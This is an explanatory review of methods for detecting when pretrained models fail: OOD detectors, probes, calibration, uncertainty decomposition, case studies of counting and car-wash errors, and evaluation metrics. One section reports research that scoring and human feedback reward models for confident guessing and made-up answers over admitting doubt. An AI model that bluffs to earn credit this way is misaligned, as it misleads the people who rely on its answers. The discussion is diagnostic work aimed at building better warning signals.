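# Detecting when large pretrained models are unreliable: probes, out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty layers

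## What it means for a pretrained model to be reliable

A pretrained model is a neural network that developers train once, on a large and varied body of text or images, and then use for many tasks. Such models answer questions, sort photographs and write software, often well. They also fail on inputs that look easy to a person, often while assigning a high probability to the wrong answer. Retraining a large model to remove its failures is expensive, and most users cannot do it because another company holds the model. A cheaper option is to leave the model unchanged and attach an add-on that flags answers that may be wrong. The add-on may be a detector of unfamiliar inputs, a small classifier that predicts errors, or a new layer that changes the model's output probabilities.

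### From an input to a probability

Pretraining sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller dataset for one task. A frozen model's weights stay the same while someone adds a component to it.

Take a classifier that names the breed of the dog in a photograph. A vision transformer, a common design for such classifiers, cuts the photograph into patches and represents each patch as a vector, a list of numbers. Layer after layer updates these vectors. The vector for one patch at one layer is a hidden state, and a probe is a small classifier that somebody trains on a frozen model's hidden states. The final layer turns the last hidden state into one number per breed, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

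$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model gives three breeds logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The largest, called the top-class probability, is the usual proxy for the model's confidence.

The formula explains much of the problem. It makes the probabilities sum to one over the breeds on the list, so the model assigns a breed even to a photograph of a teapot. It also depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of −5, −7 and −9 give the same three probabilities as 5, 3 and 1. Any information the overall size of the logits held about whether the input was unusual is therefore lost, which is one reason to build detectors on logits or hidden states.

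A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities, picks a token and appends it to the text. The probability of the whole answer, called the sequence probability, is the product of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

### A definition of reliability

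Much of this field follows the definition of reliability in *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which borrows the term from reliability engineering, the discipline concerned with risk assessment and fault tolerance. Under this definition, a reliable model works consistently across real-world settings, which requires three abilities. It should represent its own uncertainty, so that people know when to trust a prediction and when to hand the case to a human. It should generalise robustly, keeping its accuracy and the quality of its probabilities when the data change. It should also adapt to new data using few labelled examples. Tran, Liu and colleagues turned these requirements into ten types of task over 40 datasets and used them to test Plex, their own family of extended vision and language models.

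Their standard is strict in that the model must meet all the requirements at once, using its ordinary output and no tuning for any single task. They had seen specialised methods improve the recognition of unknown classes at the expense of other tasks. Most add-ons are not designed to be this general, since each is fitted to one model and usually to one kind of data.

An add-on that only issues warnings addresses the uncertainty requirement. It also has to be tested for robust generalisation, because a warning signal that works only on familiar data is of little use. Adaptation concerns how efficiently a model learns something new, which is a separate task, so the discussion below leaves it out.

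### Three ways for the data to change

Data are in-distribution for a component when they come from the same source as the data it was trained or fitted on. A distribution shift is a difference between the training or fitting data and the data the component receives in use. Tran and colleagues illustrate the types of shift with dogs, and their examples also apply to the breed classifier.

Suppose an image classifier was trained only on photographs, and a user submits a drawing of a beagle. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but the relation between input and correct label, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. The correct label for the drawing is still "beagle", which is one of the labels the classifier can output.

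Semantic shift occurs when a model is given inputs from classes that were absent from its training, such as a photograph of a coyote shown to a classifier that wasn't trained on coyotes. None of the model's possible labels is correct, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, concludes that the model should not make a prediction.

Subpopulation shift, in which the mix of familiar inputs changes, is harder to notice. Suppose the classifier is right on 90% of dogs overall but only 70% of terriers. A kennel that uses it only on terriers will get 70% accuracy, and a detector of unfamiliar images would miss the problem because the training data included similar images.

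Covariate and semantic shift can occur together, as in a drawing of a coyote. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) therefore treats them as two independent axes. In its example of a driving system, one detector has to flag a bicycle, for which the system has no category, and another has to flag nightfall, when the categories are familiar but performance is likely to drop.

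The terminology is not settled. Older work often used "out-of-distribution" only for new classes, while Tran and colleagues use it for any shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines semantic shift in terms of the relation between input and target, but most of the detection literature uses it to mean new classes. Here, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means deciding whether an input comes from a source or class absent from the reference data. The coyote, which looks much like a dog, is a near-OOD input, and the teapot is far-OOD.

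### Unfamiliar, wrong, or overconfident

People may want a warning signal to answer any of three questions, and a method that works for one can work poorly for the others.

*Is this input unfamiliar?* For the coyote, the answer is yes. OOD detection addresses this question, and the answer depends on the reference data, not on which model is in use.

Failure prediction means predicting whether a model's answer is wrong, on familiar or unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier may label a sharp, ordinary photograph of a husky as a malamute, even though nothing about the image is new. Whether an input causes an error depends on the model, because a different model may get the same photograph right.

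Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "beagle" with a probability of 80%. One photograph is not enough to tell whether 80% was the right number, so one has to collect many answers given at about 80% and count how many are correct. If 80% of them are, the model is calibrated at that level. Calibration alone is not enough to identify likely errors. A classifier that is right on 70% of photographs and assigns 70% confidence to every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to check.

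The difference between unfamiliar inputs and inputs a model gets wrong has drawn the most argument. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) call the set of inputs on which a model is correct its scope. They argue that a safety monitor should look for inputs outside that scope, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for this. They brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightening. No level of brightening marks where "out of distribution" begins. At the mildest level, a detector that rejected every brightened image would discard about four right answers for each wrong one.

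One experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each test image to reject every unfamiliar image and accept every familiar one. The simulation covered 27 unfamiliar datasets and two networks, and measured how many of the networks' errors the detector caught. Such a detector should do best on new classes, because any answer to an image of a new class is wrong. Yet in most of the 18 new-class tests it missed more than 7% of the errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many images that the networks had classified correctly.

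The 7% depends partly on how the tests mix familiar and new-class images. If a test holds equal numbers of each, and the classifier gets 6.3% of the familiar images and all of the new-class ones wrong, a perfect detector of new classes misses 6.3 of every 106.3 errors, or about 6%. A larger share of new-class images would lower that figure. The tests also used small image classifiers that have long since been superseded, but a test of familiarity cannot find the mistakes that a model of any size makes on familiar data.

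According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), detectors meant to find new classes rely heavily on changes in style, so they tend to reject restyled images of classes the model can handle. For example, they are likely to flag a drawing of a beagle, even though the classifier may label it correctly.

More recent work supports treating OOD detection and failure prediction as separate problems. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which techniques optimised for OOD detection generally did worse at predicting failures. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network in two ways on photographs of 100 classes. Training on images spliced together from pieces of others made the network better at flagging handwritten digits as foreign, but made its confidence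 a worse guide to its errors on ordinary photographs.

In the proposed remedy, the system first checks whether the input is familiar enough, then whether the label is trustworthy enough, using a separate score and threshold for each. It accepts the answer only if both checks pass. Adding the familiarity score clearly helped when the foreign images differed plainly from the training data, but it improved little on the top-class probability alone when the images were closer to that data (near-OOD). A familiarity check would therefore help the breed classifier more with teapots than with coyotes, where a mistaken label is easier to believe.

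OOD detectors still have a practical advantage in that they need only a sample of normal data, while a failure predictor fitted to known mistakes needs labeled examples. And when the main danger is inputs from new classes, an unfamiliar input does imply a wrong prediction.

### Two sources of uncertainty

The breed classifier might split its probability evenly between husky and malamute for two possible reasons. The photograph may show the dog from behind in fog, so that no expert could tell the breed. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, which no further training would let a model forecast better than 50% heads. Or the photograph may be clear, but the training set may have held too few malamutes. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with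 more photographs of malamutes.

Ambiguity in the data can be measured when several people have labelled the same item. Tran and colleagues used individual human ratings of images in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, to build a distribution of labels for each image, which they could compare with a model's probabilities. A reliable model's probabilities should match the raters' disagreement. Language is more complicated because many different sentences can be correct. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model may produce varied responses even when it has no uncertainty about the answer, because the question is ambiguous or the answer has several good phrasings.

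A standard formula, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) sets out, splits the total into the two parts:

$$H(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right] + I(y; \theta)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one answer has all the probability and one bit for a fair coin. $\theta$ is the model's weights, and the average is over different sets of weights that would all fit the training data. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the spread that remains within each version of the model. The second is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which measures how much the versions disagree.

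Suppose two versions of the breed classifier both give husky and malamute 50% each. The total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If instead one version is certain of husky and the other is certain of malamute, their average is still 50–50 and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic. A single frozen model supplies only one distribution, so its output probabilities alone are not enough to tell which case applies. Comparing many versions of a large language model is rarely feasible. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* reports that the epistemic term has no tractable estimator at that scale and uses an approximation based on variance instead.

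Some researchers doubt that the split is worth the effort. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls it too crude for language models, where randomness also enters through the prompt. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) drops it on the grounds that the line is not always clear and is irrelevant for many applications. Even *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025), which aims to measure only missing knowledge, has to assume that its carefully chosen questions contain little ambiguity. The sceptics have a good case when the goal is only to warn that an answer may be wrong, since it can be wrong for either reason. The distinction is useful afterwards, when somebody has to decide whether to ask the user for a clearer question or to collect more data.

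### What the user can reach

The add-ons someone can build depend on how much of the model they can access. Each row of the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | What the builder can use | Add-ons it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The final answer | Asking the model to state its confidence; comparing repeated answers; a separate estimator that reads question and answer |
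| Token probabilities | The probability of each generated token, sometimes with its main rivals | Scores from sequence probability, the least likely token, or entropy |
| Hidden states | The vectors inside the model | Probes; detectors that compare an input's features with reference data |
| Weights | The whole model, open to change | Extension layers that alter the output probabilities; fine-tuning |

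Papers label these levels of access inconsistently. Text-only access is usually called "black-box", but *UQLM* (2025), which describes a software package, calls methods that need only token probabilities "white-box".

Users of closed models, which companies offer only through a programming interface, can usually see only text or, at best, token probabilities, which are becoming less available. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for token log-probabilities whenever the model's reasoning is switched on, and developers cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer that lets developers call Claude models with OpenAI's software ignores such requests and always leaves the log-probability field empty. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for the Gemini models on Google's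 cloud platform. Soon afterwards, a developer posting as J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked on Google's developer forum why newer versions returned none and was told that this was intended for all 3.X models.

Users who can see only a model's text output can still use some add-ons. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that need only this text, across four models and four dataset settings, and found that none was best throughout. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate estimator on the responses of seven language models and reports that it also works on thirteen models absent from its training. These users cannot use probes, feature-based detectors or extension layers unless they switch to a model whose weights are public.

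## Finding out where the model fails and why

The choice of add-on depends on what goes wrong in the model, because an add-on can only detect a failure that leaves some trace. Stress-testing, which means giving a model inputs chosen to make it fail, reveals errors but rarely their causes. Suppose the breed classifier labels a terrier "beagle". The same error could occur because the photograph is too dark, because the training data held too few terriers of that kind, or because the classifier relied on the lawn in the background, since most beagles in its training data stood on grass.

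A tester can distinguish between these explanations by using a matched pair, which is two inputs that differ only in the feature under test, such as the same terrier on grass and on carpet. If the model's label changes, the background is responsible. Comparing a set of outdoor photographs with a separate indoor set would give weaker evidence, since the sets may also differ in lighting, breeds or how hard the dogs are to recognise.

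### Pictures with the wrong number of legs

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides 554 matched pairs of images for vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. Each pair has an ordinary picture and a copy with an unusual number of some part, such as four legs on a parrot or six wheels on a car. An image generator made both pictures, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same, and people checked every pair. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including animals, vehicles, logos and flags. Most of the counts are small because models miscount large numbers of objects even in ordinary pictures.

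For each picture, a model had to pick one of four numbers. The options for an edited picture included both the true count and the usual one. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the editing had not made the pictures hard to read. The usual count is the right answer for an ordinary picture, so a model can score well on those without counting. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the most accurate on ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right, compared with 64.6% for Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with public weights.

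The wrong answers are more informative than the accuracy. On edited pictures, 77% of the errors gave the usual count. That share would have been about a third if the errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong options, since only one of them was the usual count. The list of options doesn't explain this pattern, because the usual count still made up about 74% of the errors when the models had to complete a sentence instead. This is good evidence that prior knowledge, what a model has learned about parrots in general, often overrides what the picture shows.

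Ordinary difficulty with counting also contributes to the errors, since accuracy on edited pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. The models gave the usual count more often when the editors had removed a part (64–67% of cases) than when they had added one (22–36%). A missing leg, unlike an extra tail, leaves nothing in the picture to notice.

The human scores are somewhat inflated. Each one is a majority vote of 25 annotators, which removes individual mistakes. The annotators had also already seen pictures with unusual counts, because these made up six of the ten pictures in the trial they passed to qualify. A single person with no warning would probably do a little worse, but not 48 points worse.

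Alzahrani and colleagues then looked for what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the trigger is the picture and not the word. They tried four other changes, with these average effects on the edited pictures, in percentage points:

| Change | Models | Accuracy | Share of answers giving the usual count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
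| Warn the model that some images are altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Let the model reason at length before answering | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| Redirect attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Blurring makes the animal harder to recognise but leaves its legs sharp, so the gain suggests that recognising the subject causes some of the errors. Even with the warning to count only what was visible, models remained at 53.8%. The reasoning result comes from one run per model, with some randomness in the output, so the figures for individual models may shift.

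Redirecting attention needs a little explanation. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each image patch contributes to the next hidden state. The model computes a logit $z$ for each patch and converts the logits to weights with the softmax function. In two models that the researchers examined, the counted parts received more attention before correct answers than before wrong ones (35.2% more in one and 19.6% more in the other). The researchers therefore raised the logits for those patches:

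$$\tilde{z} = z + \log \alpha$$

Adding $\log \alpha$ to a patch's logit multiplies its weight by $\alpha$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to one, because softmax exponentiates the logits. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 2 or 3 in a small share of the attention heads, the parallel units that compute these weights. This adds no new information, so any improvement must come from evidence the model had encoded but not used. The improvement of 3.3 points is an upper bound, because the researchers tried twelve settings on each model and reported the best.

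All four gains are small compared with the 42-point drop, and each leaves most of the failure unexplained, or at least uncorrected. Blurring and redirected attention also rely on boxes that annotators drew around the relevant parts. Nobody would have these boxes for a new photograph, so the two methods are useful for diagnosis but wouldn't work as remedies in this form.

### The right count inside, the wrong count in the answer

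Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that a model can encode information without using it, in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small vision-language model from scratch so they could control exactly what it saw in training. The images showed Go boards, with black stones to count and white stones as distractions. The model practised counting up to 99 characters in text, but its training images never had more than 49 black stones.

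The model was right on every board with up to 49 stones and on none with 50 or more, even though it could still count 50 to 99 characters in text without a mistake. The failure begins exactly where the training data end, which nobody outside the company could establish for a commercial model. This is strong evidence that thin coverage in training can cause a failure.

The researchers then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, to decide whether each image patch contained a black stone. It too trained only on boards with at most 49 stones. Adding up its decisions over the 361 patches gives what they call the hidden number:

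$$N_H = \sum_{i=1}^{361} f(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the hidden state for patch $i$, and $f$ is 1 if the probe detects a stone and 0 otherwise. The hidden number matched the true count on boards with as many as 120 stones. The model's own answers on those boards were far off. They clustered on 49, the largest count in its training images, and on small numbers such as 5 and 6, and some were blank.

A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answer. To rule this out, Pang and colleagues masked one to five of the patches where the probe had found stones, and the model's answer fell by exactly the number masked. They ran this check on boards within the trained range, where the model could still count. The result therefore shows that the model normally uses these features, but it doesn't show what happens to them on fuller boards.

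The probe locates the stones, but the formula that counts them is outside the model. Hidden states that mark the positions of 75 stones contain enough information to work out the number 75, but this does not show that the model has worked it out. In a more direct test, the model had to decide whether a board and a string of characters held the same number of items. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, it was right more than 70% of the time, against 50% for guessing, although it could not name any of those counts. The model therefore keeps some sense of quantity beyond the training range, but it is much less exact than the probe's total.

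Pang and colleagues also found that counting in images and counting in text mostly relied on different attention heads. They conclude that the model has no shared representation of number, and that more data alone will not fix this. The first conclusion fits their results. To support the second, they would have had to show that the model still failed after training on fuller boards. They did not, and its accuracy was perfect within the range that the training images covered.

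To see whether the pattern holds at scale, the researchers repeated the tests on Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, a large model with public weights, using smaller boards with up to 20 stones. Its accuracy dropped with more than about five stones and was close to zero by 15. The probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. Further probes recovered the quantity with over 99% accuracy from the first 40 layers of the model's language component, and somewhat less well from the last 20 or so. The researchers had no control over this model's training data, so the test supports the claim that the model has information it doesn't use, but provides little evidence about coverage. Plain boards are also easy for the image encoder. In a crowded street scene, where objects overlap, the encoder itself may miss some of them.

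### When a surface cue decides the answer

In early 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four told him to walk, even though the car had to be there to be washed (*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026). *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to salience bias, in which the number in the question leads the model to overlook an unstated requirement.

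A single question cannot establish that, but a matched pair can. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the car wash with a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For the coffee shop, the sensible answer changes from walking to driving as the distance grows. For the car wash, it is always to drive. The measure is the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the two answers:

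$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

A positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking for all six phrasings of the car-wash question. Replacing the coffee shop with the car wash lowered each model's score by a roughly constant amount at every distance, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. A model that had taken the requirement into account would prefer driving equally strongly at every distance, but none of the seven did. Hiding or contradicting the distance moved every model towards driving, whereas altering the stated goal had smaller effects in both directions.

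Distance is a spurious feature here because it usually goes along with the right answer but does not determine it. Most questions about walking or driving do depend on distance, so a model that relies on it will usually be right. The lawn behind the beagle is the same kind of feature. The experiment shows convincingly which words in the question change the answer. The model plausibly learned to rely on distance from similar questions in its training data, but confirming this would require searching those data.

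### Are the failures puzzling?

A mistake seems puzzling when people assume that they would never make it themselves. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports how often each model answered the same question correctly in ten runs. Five were right every time and 33 were never right. Wunderlich, who ran the test and works for Opper, a company that sells access to models, writes that any human instinctively knows the answer. But when he had the same question put to 10,000 people, only 71.5% correctly chose to drive, about the same rate as GPT-5, which was right in seven of its ten runs.

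The respondents chose between two buttons and had no particular reason to think hard, so people with a dirty car would no doubt do better. Still, the human baseline affects how to interpret a model's failure. A model that fails every time does worse than people, but the question is partly a trick that people also fall for. The unusual pictures are a better example of a puzzling failure, since people hardly ever get them wrong.

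One viral question is also a poor measure of any particular model. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, was right in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs. In *The Model Says Walk*, the same model was the exception, favouring driving for all six car-wash phrasings. The two tests differed in wording, distance and answer format, and at least one of these differences was evidently enough to reverse the result.

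Researchers often call a model "jagged" when it does very well on some hard tasks and badly on some easy ones. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, turn this into a measurement. For each task $i$, they compare the model's score $x_i$ with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of human scores:

$$d_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

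They cap the result at a limit such as ±3, so that one superhuman score cannot dominate the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these values across tasks. A model that is above or below people by the same amount on every task has an index of zero.

The worked example uses two tasks. On a mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human mean of 6.24 (the standard deviation was 3.5). On a set of visual puzzles it scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human mean of 64.2%. These results give an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, the model's successor, improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics, so its index fell to 0.91. These figures are only illustrative, and they compare the model with experts in mathematics but with ordinary people on the puzzles. Choosing different comparison groups would change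 the index.

The results on individual tasks are the useful part for someone planning a warning signal. Users have little reason to check answers to questions they find easy, so warnings are most useful on tasks where the model does much worse than ordinary people.

### Training that rewards guessing

None of the causes so far explains why a model answers confidently instead of admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how developers train and grade models. The paper argues that a model learns during pretraining to produce text that resembles its data. Where it cannot distinguish false statements from true ones, it will produce some false statements, just as a classifier makes errors on classes it cannot separate. Developers later tune models to do well on tests, most of which reward guessing.

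The incentive is simple to work out. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from leaving a blank, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer instead cost three points, guessing would be worth

$$p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3$$

points on average, and would pay only when $p$ was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the field to change the scoring of its main benchmarks. Adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive in place everywhere else.

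Human feedback may also encourage models to make up answers. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer fluent and confident ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses these explanations alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. If the proof is right, better scoring could make false answers rarer but not eliminate them.

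The guessing argument is a persuasive explanation of why models answer at all, but it does not predict which wrong answer they will give. It therefore cannot account for the 77% of counting errors that fell on the usual number. The counting test could not have checked the argument because its four options did not include "I don't know". A direct test would train two copies of a model identically except for the scoring rule and compare how often each declined to answer.

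### How far current models still fail

Models' vision has improved quickly, and some well-known weaknesses are gone. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) reports September 2026 tests of six leading models on 55 benchmarks. In two-dimensional spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as people (96.0 against 95.8), but the other five models scored between 79.3 and 89.1. Astra still scored below people in counting (82.7 against 94.0) and visual recognition (77.0 against 98.9).

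The widest gap was in microscopy and pathology, where Astra scored 23.8 and the human reference was 82.0. A specialist model reached 57.1, and none of the other five general models did better than Astra. The general models could often find a cell nucleus and trace its outline, but they struggled to name its type. Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, according to OpenAI.

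The survey compares scores and does not test causes, but an obvious possible cause is thin coverage in the training data, since labelled images of rare cell types are scarce compared with photographs of dogs. The failure would not puzzle most users, because people need training to tell types of nucleus apart and most would not expect to manage it themselves.

Models did much worse on a test of tasks that people do find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 17 tasks that require looking back at an image repeatedly, such as following a tangled rope from end to end or counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine of the 85 items (10.6%) and none in 11 of the 17 tasks.

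In counting tasks, the models fell further short the more there was to count. When tracing a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. When asked to name the differences between two panels, they answered "none" on nearly every item in several runs. Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 without the images at its lowest reasoning setting. It solved two of the 85 items, the same number as with the images at that setting. Raising reasoning to the maximum setting increased the score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item.

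Letting models write and run their own image-processing code helped more. Three coding agents solved between 24.7% and 50.6% of the items. Many of the remaining failures came from errors that the agents didn't notice. In one maze, an agent's code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though checking the picture would have ruled it out.

These results date from July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and are a poor guide to how Astra would do because it has improved on other spatial tests. Zhang and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped very little, while Rasheed and colleagues found that it brought Astra up to the reference level in two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The difference in models or in tasks could explain this disagreement. Both studies found that tools help with counting. In the survey, Astra did better when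 it first marked each object and then counted the marks, which is similar to what Pang and colleagues did with their probe and a sum.

### Which causes leave a trace

Guessing should be the easiest to detect. A model that guesses may spread its probability over several answers even when its text sounds certain, and an add-on with access to token probabilities can measure that spread. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites earlier work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Training on human preferences may weaken the signal if it makes a model confident even when it is guessing.

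When the model encodes information but does not use it, its hidden states conflict with its answer, which is a more specific sign of failure. On the Go boards, an add-on could compare the probe's total with the model's answer and issue a warning whenever they differed. However, someone has to know in advance which quantity to probe for, because a probe for black stones can't check an answer about parrots.

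An answer that comes from prior knowledge is harder to catch because it may show no sign of uncertainty. The difference in attention between right and wrong answers is a possible signal, but Alzahrani and colleagues measured it as an average over many pictures, using boxes that marked where to look. Their result doesn't establish whether it can identify a single wrong answer without the boxes.

Inputs that the training data covers thinly may look unfamiliar, and OOD detectors are designed to flag unfamiliar inputs. But a Go board with 50 stones looks almost the same as one with 49, and the probe worked equally well on both, so the hidden state of any one patch probably doesn't show that the board is outside the training range. A detector would have to use the whole board. Outsiders also seldom have a large model's pretraining data, so they must choose other reference data for comparison.

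Simple signals work worst on errors caused by spurious features. The car-wash question is made of ordinary words, so it would not look unfamiliar. The six models that favoured walking had average scores between 2.2 and 13.8. If "walk" and "drive" are the only possible answers, those scores mean probabilities of about 90% and more than 99.99% for the wrong one. Asking the question several times would expose the 15 models in Wunderlich's test that were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, but not the 33 that gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs. To catch errors like these, an add-on would probably have to learn from examples already marked as wrong.

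## Measuring a warning signal, and the simple scores it must beat

Every pretrained model already provides some warning signals, such as the probability it assigns to its own answer. A trained add-on is worth the effort only if it detects errors better than these signals do. Common measures of how well a signal works can rank the same signals differently, because each omits something that another includes.

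### Six measures on ten answers

Suppose the breed classifier labels ten photographs. Seven labels are right, with confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60. Three are wrong, with confidences of 0.92, 0.65 and 0.40.

Most papers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

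$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the seven right labels with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right label has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. Three right labels rank above the error at 0.92, six above the error at 0.65 and all seven above the error at 0.40, so the AUROC is 16/21, or 0.76. A perfect signal scores 1 and a random one 0.5. AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't show whether labels given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

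The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance looks at a single threshold $\tau$, set so that 95% of the right answers pass:

$$\text{FPR}_{95} = P(c_{\text{wrong}} \ge \tau), \quad \text{where } P(c_{\text{right}} \ge \tau) = 0.95$$

With only seven right labels, reaching 95% requires accepting all of them, so the threshold is 0.60. Two of the three errors also pass, a rate of 67%. If the classifier had given the last right label 0.66 instead of 0.60, the rate would have halved, so the measure is unstable on small samples. It also doesn't show how the signal performs at other thresholds.

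OOD detection uses the same measure, with familiar inputs in place of right answers and unfamiliar inputs in place of wrong ones. It is worth checking which mistake a paper counts, because the description may not match the formula. In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the rate as familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar, but their formula counts unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted as familiar.

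Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the confidences match the accuracy. It sorts the $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

With five equal bins, the top bin holds six labels, with a mean confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.83. The ECE across all five bins is 0.10, but with ten bins it would be 0.18 for the same labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that papers rarely justify their choice of bins. A classifier that is right 70% of the time can also bring its ECE to zero by assigning 70% confidence to every photograph.

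The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

The ten labels have a Brier score of 0.171, and the error at 0.92 accounts for about half of that. On average, a classifier gets its best (lowest) Brier score by reporting the true probabilities, so the 70% trick doesn't work. However, the score combines accuracy, calibration and ranking, so a bad score doesn't show which of the three caused it.

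The accuracy-coverage curve is closest to how people use a warning signal. It plots accuracy on the answers that the model keeps against coverage, the share that it keeps:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{c_i \ge \tau\}}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{c_i \ge \tau \text{ and right}\}}{\#\{c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

Dropping the two least confident labels removes one error and one correct label, which raises accuracy only from 70% to 75%. To reach 100%, the classifier would have to drop seven of the ten labels, because one error has a confidence of 0.92, the fourth highest. The height of the curve depends on the model's accuracy before any abstention, so a weak signal on an accurate model can look better than a strong signal on an inaccurate one.

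The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) corrects for this by comparing the curve with a perfect signal, which would reject all the errors first, and with random rejection:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area between the signal's curve and random rejection}}{\text{area between the perfect curve and random rejection}}$$

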